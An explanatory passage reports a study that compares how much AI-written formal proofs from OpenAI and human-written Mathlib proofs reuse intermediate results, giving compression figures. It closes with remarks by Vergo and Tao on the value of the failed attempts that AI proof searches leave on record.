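In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled a random sample of 96 projects from OpenAI's library and compared the proof terms of these AI-written formal proofs with those of Mathlib's human-written ones. He measured how much of the possible compression each proof achieved by reusing results. For example, if a proof repeats the same 100-step argument ten times, proving it once and reusing the result would save about 900 steps, so a version that saves 300 achieves a third of the possible compression.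 OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible compression on average, compared with 73% for Mathlib's. Among proofs that call no automated tactics, the figures were 55% and 86%. Intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs larger, compared with 13% of Mathlib's.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because Mathlib is a polished library whose contributors review one another's proofs. Reuse is also only an indirect sign of understanding. Still, a person who notices an argument recurring will usually turn it into a lemma, which others can then apply elsewhere.

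Some of the missing insight may be preserved in the record of how a system found its proof. In the exchange with Riehl, Eric Vergo pointed out that a model working with Lean leaves a complete record of its failed attempts, error messages and changes of plan, whereas people forget theirs and wipe their blackboards. Tao replied that in his work with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions, the intermediate attempts were in some ways more interesting than the final results.
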